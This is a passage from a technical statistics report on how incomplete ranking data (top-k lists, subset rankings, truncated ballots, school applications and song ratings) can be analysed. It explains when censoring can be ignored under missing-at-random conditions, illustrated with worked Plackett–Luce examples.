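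Adolph (2011), in *Small Sample Properties of Partially-Observed Rank Data Estimators*, tested a related shortcut on 2,000 simulated datasets. The task was to estimate how a personal characteristic affects someone's rank in an organisation. The analyst knew whether each person was in the top, middle or bottom third, but knew exact ranks in only some of these tiers, or in none. Ordered probit, which treats everyone in a tier as tied, was always substantially biased, even with 729 people, and its confidence intervals were far too narrow. Regression on only the people with known ranks also gave intervals that were too narrow. A model that treated each unknown rank as uncertain within its tier had low bias and intervals of about the right width in almost every scenario. Adolph didn't study preference lists or test average ranks, so this is indirect evidence for treating unlisted ranks as unknown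 within limits instead of replacing them with a single value.

### Telling top-k lists from subset rankings

Ignoring unlisted items is correct when the data really are subset rankings. The Plackett–Luce probability of a subset ranking x₁, …, xₖ is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_k) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{w_{x_t}}{w_{x_t} + \cdots + w_{x_k}}$$

where the denominators include only listed items, unlike those for a top-k list. With weights of 14, 5 and 1, the answer "A, B" has probability 14/19 = 0.737 as a subset ranking but 14/20 × 5/6 = 0.583 as a top-2 list.

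Race results are a typical case. In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) analyse 36 NASCAR races, in each of which 42 or 43 of the 83 drivers took part. A driver who missed a race should not be treated as having finished behind the others. In *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, Hao and Austerweil (2025) apply the same formula to the order in which diseases affect biomarkers, which are measurable signs of illness. Each disease's ranking covers only its own biomarkers, so a biomarker's absence does not mean that it changes last. In the Eurovision Song Contest, jurors rank every song except their own country's. Romano and colleagues treat that song as missing, because putting it last would imply that every juror thinks their own country's song is the worst.

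Software can determine how partial rankings are treated without the analyst noticing. Turner and colleagues compared packages for fitting the Plackett–Luce model and found that PlackettLuce and choix accepted only subset rankings, while PLMIX, ROlogit and mixedMem accepted only top-k lists. An analyst who gives top-k lists to PlackettLuce or choix will get estimates with the bias in the 14, 5, 1 example, and no error message.

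The kind of list people gave depends on the question they answered, so an analyst should check which items each person could choose from and whether they had to rank them all. Some surveys combine the two kinds, such as by showing each person six of 20 products and asking for the best three. In such cases, according to *Multi-Attribute Preferences* (2024), the denominators should include every item the person could have chosen, whether or not they listed it. If the documentation is missing, the number of rankings each item appears in may show which kind of list was collected. Items assigned at random should each appear in about the same number of rankings, whereas popular items appear more often on top-k lists.

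The subset formula also requires that people's preferences did not determine which items they ranked. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues checked this with 5,000 people's full rankings of ten kinds of sushi, keeping only one pair of items from each person's ranking. Choosing the pair at random causes no bias, and it gave better estimates than always taking the items in the same two positions of the ranking.

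Ballots are harder to classify, because voters may leave out candidates they dislike as well as candidates they don't know. *Ranking with Confidence* (Zhang, 2026) argues against treating unranked candidates as tied for last, because that interprets neutrality or lack of knowledge as disapproval. It instead estimates each pairwise preference from only the voters who ranked both candidates. This works if voters left out candidates for reasons unrelated to how much they would like them. If they left out the ones they liked least, the estimates have the same bias as in the sushi and 14, 5, 1 examples, where the analyst saw only the items in certain positions. A survey can reduce the ambiguity by letting people mark the candidates they don't know.

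## When the censoring process can be ignored

An analyst who keeps the short lists and reads them correctly still has to deal with the censoring process. The first section gave the probability of a list τ of length k as a sum over its completions. With θ for the parameters of the preference model, such as the Plackett–Luce weights, and φ for those of the censoring process, it is

$$P(\tau) = \sum_{\pi \in C(\tau)} P(k \mid \pi; \varphi)\,P(\pi; \theta)$$

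Analysts rarely know much about φ, so they would like to drop P(k | π; φ) and use only the preference model. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when this is safe for any kind of missing data.

### Three conditions on stopping

Rubin's central condition is that data are *missing at random*. Given the observed data, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps must be the same whatever the missing values are. In a top-k list, the missing part is the order of the unlisted items. Nakamura and colleagues therefore write the condition as

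$$P(k \mid \pi) = P(k \mid \pi') \quad \text{for all } \pi, \pi' \text{ in } C(\tau)$$

With three items, the list "A" can be completed as ABC or ACB. People who hold these two rankings must be equally likely to stop after one name. People who put B first may stop at a different rate.

Data are *missing completely at random* if P(k | π) is the same for all n! rankings, so supporters of A, B and C stop at the same rate. They are *missing not at random* if the chance of stopping depends on the order of the unlisted items, even among people with the same listed items.

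*Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) gives a medical example of data that are missing at random but not completely at random. A doctor runs a second test only on patients whose first test is positive, so whether the second result is missing depends on the first result, which the doctor always knows. Rankings are missing data in the same way when voters stop because of the names they have already written.

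Imagine that people write a top-k list from the top and decide after each name whether to stop. The data are missing at random exactly when the probability of stopping at each point depends only on the names written so far. If the data are missing at random, the probability of stopping after one name is a function f₁ of the first name, and the probability of stopping after two is a function f₂ of the first two. Among people who continue past the first name, the share who stop after the second is then f₂/(1 − f₁), which depends only on the first two names. The same argument works for every later name. Conversely, if each decision depends only on the names written so far, multiplying the probabilities of the decisions gives a P(k | π) that doesn't depend on the unlisted items.

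Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin stated the condition only for the data actually observed, whereas most later authors require it for every dataset that could have occurred. If everyone in a sample happens to give a full ranking, the data satisfy Rubin's version automatically, even if people with certain rankings might have stopped early in another sample. Claims about bias, standard errors and confidence intervals concern repeated samples, so they need the wider version, which this report uses.

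### How the censoring process drops out

If the data are missing at random, P(k | π; φ) has the same value for every completion of a list. It can be written P(k | τ; φ) and moved outside the sum:

$$P(\tau) = P(k \mid \tau; \varphi) \times \sum_{\pi \in C(\tau)} P(\pi; \theta)$$

The likelihood of a whole dataset is a product of such terms, so it factors into a length part that contains only φ and a preference part that contains only θ. The same θ therefore maximises the likelihood whatever the value of φ. An analyst can estimate θ by maximising the preference part, without estimating φ, and the censoring process is then called *ignorable*.

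The example of 1,000 voters from the section on discarding partial rankings shows the split in numbers. There, 80% of A's supporters and 20% of everyone else name only their favourite, which gives 400 one-name lists and 100 full ones from A's supporters, and 100 one-name lists and 400 full ones from everyone else. The length part of the likelihood is

$$0.8^{400} \times 0.2^{100} \times 0.2^{100} \times 0.8^{400} = 0.8^{800} \times 0.2^{200}$$

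The censoring part of the likelihood doesn't contain the weights, so it multiplies the likelihood of every set of weights by the same number. The preference part contains the first choices of all 1,000 voters and the second choices of the 500 who gave them, and it is largest at the true weights.

Rubin's second requirement for likelihood and Bayesian inference is that the parameters of the two parts be distinct. Seaman and colleagues define this to mean that any value of θ can occur with any value of φ. In a Bayesian analysis, θ and φ must also be independent in the prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data.

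This second requirement matters less than the requirement that the data be missing at random. Suppose that supporters of popular candidates see little need for a second choice, and that the chance of stopping after one name equals the weight of the candidate named. The data are still missing at random, but the share of A's supporters who stop early is also an estimate of A's weight. An analyst who ignores the list lengths therefore gets less precise estimates, but not biased ones. Seaman and colleagues show that if the analyst knew the true stopping probabilities and put them into the likelihood as fixed numbers, they would cancel, leaving the likelihood that ignores them.

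Even when the censoring process can be ignored, the method for calculating standard errors matters. Software can use how sharply the likelihood peaks for the observed data (the observed information) or the average sharpness over hypothetical datasets (the expected information). Without a model of the censoring process, that average is correct only if the data are missing completely at random, so Seaman and colleagues recommend the observed information.

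### Discarding short lists needs a stronger condition

The table lists four ways list lengths can arise. "Consistent" here means consistent if the preference model is correct and the lists contain enough information to estimate it.

| What determines list length | Condition satisfied | Full-only analysis | Likelihood of all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form asks everyone for k names | Missing completely at random | Impossible if k is below n − 1 | Consistent |
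| Chance, or anything else unrelated to preferences | Missing completely at random | Consistent but less precise | Consistent |
| The items already listed | Missing at random | Generally biased | Consistent |
| The order of the unlisted items | Missing not at random | Generally biased | Generally biased |

The third row gives the main reason to keep short lists. A full-only analysis has no selection bias if r(π), the probability of reporting in full, is the same for every ranking π. In general, this is guaranteed only when data are missing completely at random. An analysis based on the likelihood of all the lists needs only the weaker condition that data are missing at random.

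The 1,000-voter example belongs in the third row. Voters with the same favourite are equally likely to stop early, so the data are missing at random. But A's supporters stop early more often than everyone else, so the data are not missing completely at random. Analysing only the full ballots therefore wrongly put B in the lead, while using the likelihood of all 1,000 ballots recovered the true weights.

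Rubin makes a similar distinction. Likelihood and Bayesian methods need data to be missing at random, while methods that compare a statistic with its distribution over repeated samples also need the observed data to be "observed at random". Seaman and colleagues note that the two requirements together amount to missing completely at random. This stricter requirement applies to average ranks and win rates calculated only from the items people listed.

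Keeping the partial rankings is not always safer than discarding them. An analysis of only the full rankings needs r(π) to be constant, but it doesn't matter how the other people are divided among the shorter lengths. Suppose 40% of people rank all four items, whatever their preferences, and the rest stop after one name if B is their second choice and after two names otherwise. The full rankings are then a random sample and give unbiased estimates. Estimates from the likelihood of all the lists would be biased, because the two-name lists never have B in second place. It is hard to think of a survey that would produce this pattern.

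Adjusting for recorded characteristics can also remove the bias from an analysis that uses only full rankings. Suppose older voters write shorter lists and have different preferences from younger ones, but among voters of the same age, list length is unrelated to preferences. The full rankings then underrepresent older voters but still reflect the preferences within each age group. An analyst can avoid the bias by estimating preferences separately by age and weighting the age groups by their true sizes. Seaman and colleagues note that some statisticians call this case "covariate-dependent" missing completely at random.

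### When stopping depends on the unlisted items

Neither method works in the last row of the table. Suppose 500 voters all put A first, with 300 putting B second and 200 putting C second. Of those with B second, 90% report their full ranking, but only 10% of those with C second do, perhaps because they are embarrassed to name C.

| Full ranking | Voters who hold it | Report it in full | Name only A |
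|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 500 | 290 | 210 |

Of the 290 voters who cast full ballots, 270 (93%) prefer B to C, compared with 60% of all voters. Including the 210 one-name ballots does not correct this if the likelihood ignores the censoring process, because such a likelihood implies that these voters also split 93 to 7. Only 30 of them (14%) prefer B.

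The short lists can still help answer other questions. Suppose these 500 voters belong to the electorate of 1,000 with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that everyone who puts B or C first reports a full ranking. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the 790 full ballots gives weights of about 0.41 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.17 for C, so B leads. Fitting it to all 1,000 ballots gives 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15. The estimates for B and C are still wrong, but A leads again because the short lists restore its missing first choices.

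Lu and Copas (2004), in *Missing at Random, Likelihood Ignorability and Model Completeness*, show that missing at random is necessary as well as sufficient for ignoring the censoring process when the family of distributions is "complete". This roughly means that the family is flexible enough that errors in the sum cannot cancel for every value of the parameters. A model that allows any probabilities for the n! rankings is one such family.

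### Stopping at a cut-off

People often stop ranking because nothing else appeals to them. Under Plackett–Luce, the data are still missing at random if everyone lists the items whose utility to them exceeds a personal cut-off. This holds even though stopping appears to depend on the unlisted items, since someone who lists only A must have found both B and C too unattractive to list.

The proof uses another way of generating Plackett–Luce rankings, described in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016). Each item gets an independent random arrival time, and the person ranks the items in order of arrival. An item with weight w has an exponential arrival time with mean 1/w, so the probability that it has not arrived by time t is e^(−wt). In the latent-utility form of the model from the first section, an item with utility u arrives at time e^(−u), so items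 with higher utility arrive earlier. Listing every item with utility above c is therefore the same as listing every item that arrives before time t = e^(−c).

Exponential times have no memory. If an item has not arrived by the deadline, the probability that it takes at least s longer is

$$\frac{e^{-w(t+s)}}{e^{-wt}} = e^{-ws}$$

which is the same as the probability of waiting at least s from the start. Now consider someone who lists only A. B and C have both missed the deadline, but their remaining waiting times have the same distributions as their original ones. B therefore arrives before C with probability w_B/(w_B + w_C), exactly as it does among everyone who ranks A first. Since people who stop after A have the same split between B and C as all of A's supporters, holders of A, B, C and A, C, B must be equally likely to stop there. The argument works in the same way for longer lists and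 more items.

The data are not missing completely at random, though. With weights that add up to 1, a voter lists only item i if i arrives before the deadline and everything else arrives after it. Dividing the probability of this by w_i, the probability that i comes first, gives

$$P(k = 1 \mid i \text{ first}) = \frac{(1 - e^{-w_i t})\,e^{-(1 - w_i)t}}{w_i}$$

For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a deadline of 1, this is 47.7% for A's supporters, 42.9% for B's and 40.7% for C's. Another 36.8% of voters list nobody, and this share is the same for every ranking, so leaving them out does no harm. The stopping probabilities depend on the weights, so the parameters are not distinct. As before, ignoring the list lengths loses some information but causes no bias.

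The cut-off can vary from person to person, as long as it is unrelated to how much they like the items. It can also depend on the utilities of the items already listed. For example, someone might stop when the next item would be much worse than the last one. In each case, the analyst learns only that the unlisted items missed the cut-off, not their order.

This result depends on the exact shape of the utility distribution. Suppose instead that utilities are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose also that nearly everyone puts A first, far above the cut-off. Then 76% of people prefer B to C. With a cut-off of 1, 42% of people list only A, and 69% of these prefer B to C, compared with 81% of those who list more. Maximizing a likelihood that ignores the censoring process would give an estimate of 81%. B's advantage is smaller among people who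 list only A because none of them values B above the cut-off.

The result can also fail when there are hidden groups of voters, even if each group follows Plackett–Luce. Suppose half of A's supporters belong to a group in which 90% prefer B to C, and the other half to a group in which 10% do. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second stop after naming A, then 74% of the full ballots place B above C, although only 50% of all A's supporters and 26% of those who stopped prefer B to C. Stopping is unrelated to the ranking within each group, but the analyst can't see the groups, and a short list is evidence that the voter belongs to the second.

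So a utility cut-off is reassuring only if the analyst has good reason to believe that a single Plackett–Luce model describes the whole population. Khetan and Oh avoid the issue by fixing in advance which positions each person reports, and they leave reporting patterns that depend on preferences to future research.

### Coarsening at random and the Monty Hall problem

Rubin stated his condition for tables with missing entries, and a ranking does not fit neatly into a table. In 1991, Heitjan and Rubin generalised the condition to *coarse* data, where the analyst learns only that the truth lies in some set. A top-k list is coarse data because it shows only that the person's full ranking is one of the rankings that begin with that list. As Jaeger restates the definition, data are *coarsened at random* if, for every possible report, all the truths consistent with it were equally likely to produce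 it. For top-k lists, this is the same as missing at random.

Jaeger explains the condition with the Monty Hall problem, as do Grünwald and Halpern in *Updating Probabilities*. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant chooses door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 3 to show it's empty. If we simply rule out door 3, the other two doors each have probability 1/2, so there seems to be no reason to switch to door 2.

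Whether this is right depends on how the host chooses a door. In the usual version, the host never opens the contestant's door or the one with the prize. If the prize is behind door 1, which the contestant chose, the host opens door 2 or door 3 with equal probability. If it is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. The report "not door 3" is therefore twice as likely when the prize is behind door 2. The probabilities are then 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so the contestant should switch.

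In Jaeger's variant, the host randomly opens one of the two doors without the prize before hearing the contestant's choice. The host therefore opens door 3 with probability 1/2 whether the prize is behind door 1 or door 2, so the data are coarsened at random and the answer of 1/2 is correct. The contestant sees the same thing in both versions but should draw different conclusions.

The same problem arises with the 500 voters who put A first, of whom 300 hold the ranking A, B, C and 200 hold A, C, B. Given the ballot "A", the correct odds are 30 to 180 in favour of A, C, B, because holders of that ranking were nine times as likely to hand in this ballot. Only ruling out the rankings that don't start with A would give odds of 300 to 200 in favour of A, B, C. An analyst can get the correct odds by multiplying the probability of each ranking by the probability that its holder would stop after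 A, but this requires knowing the stopping rule.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that coarsening at random is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible reports never overlap. Asking everyone for two names meets this requirement, because every full ranking agrees with exactly one top-2 list. Coarsening at random also holds if a researcher picks k at random for each person and asks for k names. In the usual Monty Hall problem, the possible reports are "door 1 or 2" and "door 1 or 3", which overlap at door 1. If the host sometimes gives each report, no rule for choosing between them makes simple conditioning right for both.

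Top-k lists of different lengths can also share completions, but only when one list is the beginning of the other, as with "A" and "A, B". The data can therefore be coarsened at random whatever the preferences are, because people can decide whether to stop after each name without considering the rest, though they may not decide that way.

### Why papers classify the same lists differently

Migali and colleagues classify top-k comparisons as missing not at random, even when everyone reports the same number of items. Under the definitions above, lists of equal length are missing completely at random. The classifications differ because they use different definitions of the missing data.

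Migali and colleagues treat the data as comparisons between pairs of items. They call the comparisons missing not at random because whether a pair appears depends on where the two items fall in the person's full ranking. However, they draw the set of reported positions independently of the ranking, so in their model preferences influence which pairs appear but not which positions people report.

When k is fixed, the censoring process can be ignored only if the analyst uses everything the list implies. In the earlier example of top-2 lists with weights of 14, 5 and 1, only 2% of the voters who prefer B to C list both items, compared with 8% of those who prefer C to B. If an analyst collects only the pairs in which both items appear, a voter's comparison of B and C is therefore four times as likely to be included if the voter prefers C. The missing comparisons are not missing at random, which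 is why Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues could find a bias in pairs taken from fixed-length lists. An analyst who uses the likelihood of the whole top-2 list avoids this bias, because every voter lists two items and the unlisted item counts as last.

In *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings*, Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz (2016) use "missing at random" in another sense. They study subset rankings and use the term for the assumption that the set of items a person ranks is independent of the person's full ranking, which matches the stronger condition, missing completely at random. They accept that this assumption is unrealistic when people choose which items to rank. In that case, they argue, the choice also carries information about absolute ranks, so the data should not be analysed as subset rankings. When a paper on rankings uses either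 term, readers should check which independence assumption it makes.

### What the data can test

Analysts can test whether lists are missing completely at random, because every list includes a first choice. If list length is unrelated to preferences, first choices should have the same distribution at every length. In the 1980 psychologists' election, a chi-squared test of whether Kiesler's share of first choices was equal across list lengths gives a statistic of over 100, far above the 5% critical value of 7.8. His share was also more than four standard errors higher on the full ballots than on the others. The probability of reporting in full therefore varied with preferences, so analyzing only the full ballots has no general justification here.

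Passing this test does not prove that lists are missing completely at random. The 500 voters who all put A first would pass it, because their first choices are the same at every list length, yet their full ballots are badly misleading. With longer lists, an analyst can also compare second choices among people with the same favourite, and so on down the list, but cannot compare the choices that people left out.

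The observed rankings alone can't show whether the data are missing at random. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any distribution of coarse reports over a finite set of possibilities could have come from a process that coarsens at random. For top-k lists, one such process works as follows. At each point in the list, a person stops with probability equal to the observed share of people who stopped there, and otherwise chooses the next item in the observed proportions. This process reproduces the data exactly, and each decision to stop depends only on the items already listed.

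Applied to the 500 voters, this construction gives an electorate in which about 466 people have the ranking A, B, C and 34 have A, C, B, and 58% of each group report their full ranking. It produces 270 ballots with B second, 20 with C second and 210 with only A, the same counts as the true electorate of 300 and 200. Collecting more ballots would not help distinguish the two electorates, even though 93% of voters prefer B to C in the constructed one and 60% do in the true one.

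Assuming a restrictive preference model makes it possible to test whether the lists are missing at random, but only jointly with the model itself. Plackett–Luce, fitted to all 1,000 ballots from the electorate containing these voters, gave B a weight of 0.36, which implied about 357 first choices. B actually received 300, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Plackett–Luce and missing at random therefore cannot both be true, but the gap does not show which is false. A's supporters may prefer B to C far more often than other voters do, in which case the lists could be missing at random and the preference model would be wrong.

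Seaman and colleagues conclude that methods assuming ignorability make analysis manageable only by relying on untestable assumptions. For rankings, the most direct evidence would come from going back to a random sample of people who stopped early and asking them to rank the remaining items. If the second choices of people who had named only A matched those of A's other supporters, ignoring the censoring process would be much easier to defend.

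## Why people stop ranking: evidence from ballots, school applications and ratings

In the 1980 psychologists' election, the number of candidates a voter ranked was related to the voter's preferences, but the ballots don't show why voters stopped ranking. Their reasons determine whether an analyst can ignore the censoring process. Most of the evidence about these reasons comes from public elections, school admissions and online ratings.

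### Ranked-choice ballots

In a ranked-choice election, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer that candidate's ballots to the next choice on each, until someone has a majority. FairVote, a group that campaigns for this system in the United States, reports that in the median race 68% of voters rank more than one candidate, or 74% in races with at least five candidates. Roughly a third name only one, about the same share as among the psychologists. Far fewer may rank every candidate. *Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives* (2026) cites a figure of under 4% for complete rankings in Cambridge city council elections from 2007 to 2017.

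Some lists are short because the ballot limits how many candidates voters can rank. Minneapolis allows three and New York City five (*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, 2023). Such a limit adds no bias to a likelihood analysis if voters rank honestly. If everyone fills the ballot, the lists are missing completely at random. If some voters stop earlier, and their decisions to stop depend only on the candidates they have already ranked, the lists are still missing at random, because the limit stops everyone else at the same point.

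Voluntary stopping is harder to classify. In *Rate of "Bullet Voting" Depends on Candidate Strength*, Otis and Zawora of FairVote report that how often voters rank backup choices depends on whether their candidate is a front-runner and whether the candidate or party encourages ranking. A front-runner's supporters may stop after one choice because they expect their second won't be counted. If this is the only reason they stop, their lower rankings are missing at random.

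Party advice could produce either kind of missingness, and the ballots would look the same in both cases. Suppose a party tells its supporters to name only its own candidate. If those who obey have the same second preferences as those who don't, the lower rankings are missing at random. But loyal supporters may be both more likely to obey and more hostile to the rival party, and then the lower rankings are missing not at random.

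List length also varies between groups of voters. FairVote found in 2021 that voters of colour tended to use more rankings. An analyst can adjust for recorded groups, as with age in the previous section, but secret ballots don't record voters' groups, so these differences can bias the estimates. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) mentions another possible reason for stopping, the mental effort of comparing many candidates. This effort need not depend on preferences, but voters may find it harder to order candidates they like about equally.

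Researchers who simulate elections have to make an assumption about why voters stop ranking. One method in the Colorado paper draws each ballot's length from the Cambridge data regardless of the ballot's content, which assumes that the rest of each ranking is missing completely at random. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) instead completes one-name ballots in proportion to the fuller ballots with the same first choice. If 30 voters write "A, B, C" and 20 write "A, C, B", then 100 ballots naming only A become 60 "A, B, C" ballots and 40 "A, C, B" ballots. This assumes that the rest of each ranking is missing at random, which neither paper's data can confirm for the voters who stopped.

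### Schools left off applications

Many cities ask families to rank schools and then assign places by an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and so on until there are no more rejections. If families can freely list as many schools as they like, they can't gain by misreporting their preferences, which gives some reason to read their applications as honest top-k lists.

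Families often stop early even when this hurts them. Awadelkarim and Ugander (2024) report in *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* that about 11% of households in San Francisco get none of the schools they listed, although a longer list could only have improved their chances. They suggest that families may find it hard to research schools, misunderstand the system or overestimate their chances of a place. Overconfidence about the schools already listed is compatible with missing at random. The effort of researching more schools may not be, because a family might stop when the remaining schools all look equally poor. It might also know nothing about them, so it has no full ranking to reveal.

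Families may also leave out schools they like. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, call this "skipping the impossible". In one of their examples, a student with a priority score of 0.5 can apply to four schools, whose lowest successful scores turn out to be 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. She lists School 1 and then School 3, and gets into School 3. Treating her list as a top-2 ranking implies that she prefers both schools to Schools 2 and 4. But School 2 could be her favourite, left out because she had no hope of reaching the 0.9 it required.

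Missing at random doesn't cover this case, because this student's true ranking may not be among the completions of her list. An analyst could treat the list as a subset ranking, which means only that she prefers School 1 to School 3. But the subset formula from the section on misread lists would still be biased, because her preferences helped determine which schools she listed.

Fack and colleagues use her admission result instead. Only Schools 3 and 4 were open to her, so if she got her favourite of the two, she prefers School 3 to School 4. Analysing one such choice per student requires no assumption about why students left schools out, but it does require that students end up at their favourite among the schools that would have admitted them, a condition economists call stability.

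Fack and colleagues simulated 500 students applying to six schools. Students could list up to four schools, and only 39% listed their true top four in order. The simulations used a Plackett–Luce model whose weights also depend on characteristics such as distance. School 3 had a true value of 1.00, relative to 0 for School 1. Treating unlisted schools as worse than listed ones gave an average estimate of −2.08, which made School 3 appear much worse than School 1 when it was actually better. The admissions method gave an average of 1.05, but its estimates varied about four times as much from sample to sample.

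The problem can occur even without a limit on list length. In another simulation, students could list every school but faced a tiny penalty for each one after the first. About 79% listed their favourites honestly, and the average estimate for School 3 was 0.57, still well below the true value.

Fack and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour among 1,590 applicants to 11 high schools in southern Paris, who could list up to eight schools. Almost everyone with enough points for one of the four most selective schools listed it, but the share of students listing it fell rapidly just below the admission cut-off. Even if weaker students like selective schools less, that would not explain a sudden change at the cut-off. The pattern remained after Fack and colleagues controlled for distance and for exam scores that schools didn't use in admissions.

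The table shows how far a typical student would travel to attend four of the schools, compared with School 1. The last column uses both admissions and the order of the listed schools.

| School | Applicants who listed it | Unlisted schools count as worse (km) | Admissions only (km) | Admissions and listed order (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 91% | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 39% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
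| 10 | 92% | 7.8 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| 11 | 80% | 5.4 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

The evidence of bias is strongest for School 8, where both alternative methods give a far higher value than the top-k reading does. It is weaker for School 11, the most selective, because the last method gives nearly the same value as the top-k reading. A statistical test rejected the top-k reading in favour of stability, but the test assumes that the rest of the model is correct. The admissions estimates also predicted the order of students' first two listed schools better, giving the observed order an average probability of about 60%, compared with 55% for the top-k reading.

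An analyst can still calculate bounds without assuming stability. If 50% of students list School X above School Y and 20% list them the other way round, then between 50% and 80% prefer X, provided students honestly order the schools they list. In Paris, the bounds were too wide to be of much use.

### Songs people choose to rate

Researchers can also ask people for the answers they left out. The internet radio service Yahoo! LaunchCast did this with song ratings in 2006. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compares the ratings 5,400 listeners had already given to songs of their choice with their ratings of ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The random songs received far fewer ratings of four or five stars out of five.

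The listeners also reported how often they rate songs, depending on what they think of them.

| Opinion of the song | Rate such songs "very often" | Rate them infrequently or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 10.0% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 13.3% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| Like | 72.6% | 2.1% |
| Love | 93.9% | 0.6% |

Listeners are least likely to rate songs they feel neutral about, so ranking every unrated song below the rated ones would put many songs they feel neutral about below songs they hate. When asked, 65% said their preferences affect which songs they rate. This suggests that the ratings are missing not at random.

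The comparison of ratings isn't conclusive. Listeners could influence which songs their station played, so they heard more songs they liked, and some of the gap may come from this rather than from their choice of which songs to rate. Marlin and colleagues also point out that a difference in overall ratings doesn't prove that data are missing not at random. For example, a listener's other ratings might predict both which songs they rate and what they think of the rest. The researchers still consider the ratings and the survey together compelling evidence.

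Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, tested whether modelling the missing ratings helps. They trained several models on songs that listeners had chosen to rate. Two of the models let the chance that a listener rates a song depend on the rating they would give it. These two predicted ratings of randomly selected songs significantly better than models that assumed ratings were missing at random. On songs that listeners had chosen to rate, a model that assumed ratings were missing at random predicted best. An analyst who tested only on those songs would therefore have picked the wrong model. Testing on held-out ballots carries the same risk, because they also contain only what voters chose to report.

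Nakamura and colleagues cite this research as a reason to doubt the missing-at-random assumption for rankings. The warning is reasonable, but rating songs differs from ranking candidates because a listener decides separately whether to rate each song, while a voter works down a list and stops once.

### Whether the lower ranks are reliable

People who do rank everything may stop paying attention partway down. Keeping all their answers could then introduce errors that shorter lists would avoid.

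Plackett–Luce makes this testable, because it uses the same weights at every step of a ranking. Estimates from first choices alone should agree, apart from chance, with estimates from second choices alone. Economists call the version of the model with item characteristics the rank-ordered logit. Chapman and Staelin (1982), in *Exploiting Rank Ordered Choice Set Data Within the Stochastic Utility Model*, proposed splitting each ranking into successive choices and using only as many ranks as give compatible estimates. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and Testing Econometric Models for Rank-Ordered Data*, also developed tests, along with a model in which the amount of noise can differ between ranks. One way to write such a model is

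$$P(x_t \text{ is chosen at step } t) = \frac{w_{x_t}^{s_t}}{w_{x_t}^{s_t} + \cdots + w_{x_n}^{s_t}}$$

where s₁ = 1. A value of 1 at a later step means that people choose as carefully as at the first, and a value of 0 means that they choose at random.

In the usual electorate, A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If everyone ranks all three but half of them pick their second choice at random, the voters who put A first split 55 to 45 between B and C instead of 60 to 40, which corresponds to s₂ of about 0.5. Fitting ordinary Plackett–Luce to the full rankings then gives weights of about 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23, whereas fitting it to first choices alone gives the correct weights.

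Whether to drop the second choices depends on the sample size. With 1,000 voters, the estimated logarithm of the ratio of B's weight to C's is typically off by about 0.14 using full rankings and 0.09 using first choices alone. With 100 voters, the error is about 0.22 using full rankings and 0.29 using first choices, so full rankings are better despite the careless answers. If everyone ranked carefully, estimating this ratio equally well from first choices alone would take more than twice as many voters.

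Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A Rank-Ordered Logit Model with Unobserved Heterogeneity in Ranking Capabilities*, assume that people differ in how many items they can rank properly and order the rest at random. They estimate the share of people at each level of ranking ability from the data, rather than using the same cut-off for everyone, so careful people's lower ranks still contribute to the estimates.

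In these tests, disagreement among voters can look like carelessness. Suppose half of A's supporters nearly always prefer B to C and the other half nearly always prefer C to B. Their second choices would split evenly, as if they had chosen at random, even though each voter was careful. Pearce, Lipman and colleagues found in *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani's Success?* (2026) that a restrictive ranking model fitted both first- and second-place votes poorly in New York City's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, while a mixture of voter groups fitted well. Awadelkarim and Ugander got their best fit to San Francisco data by letting preferences vary with position in the list, but that fit doesn't show why preferences vary.

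Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing the items in a random order. People who fill in the lower ranks carelessly may copy the order on the page, whereas real differences in taste should be unrelated to it.

### Cutting every list at the same length

Using only the first k ranks of every list discards some answers but keeps every person in the data, whereas dropping short lists removes the people who submitted them.

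In the earlier example where A's supporters often name only A, cutting all 1,000 ballots to their first choice gives the correct weights, whereas dropping the one-name ballots put B in the lead. Cutting also works when some of A's supporters stop because they are embarrassed to name C, a reason for stopping that biased the estimates from the uncut ballots. If everyone honestly lists at least k items, their top k don't depend on why they stopped later, so cutting every ranking at k removes any bias from the censoring process.

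Using only first choices lowers precision and makes the estimates depend more on the model. First choices don't directly show whether A's supporters prefer B to C, so the analyst has to rely on Plackett–Luce to infer it. Fack and colleagues mention a compromise from research on New York City schools, which checked its results using only each student's top three choices.

The method fails if the analyst first drops everyone who listed fewer than k items. In the 1980 election, 10,308 ballots named at least two candidates. Cutting these to two names and discarding the one-name ballots would put Kiesler's share of first choices at 27.3%, compared with 26.0% among all ballots. The analyst should keep one-name ballots as they are, although the likelihood is then again valid only if the choices after the first name are missing at random.

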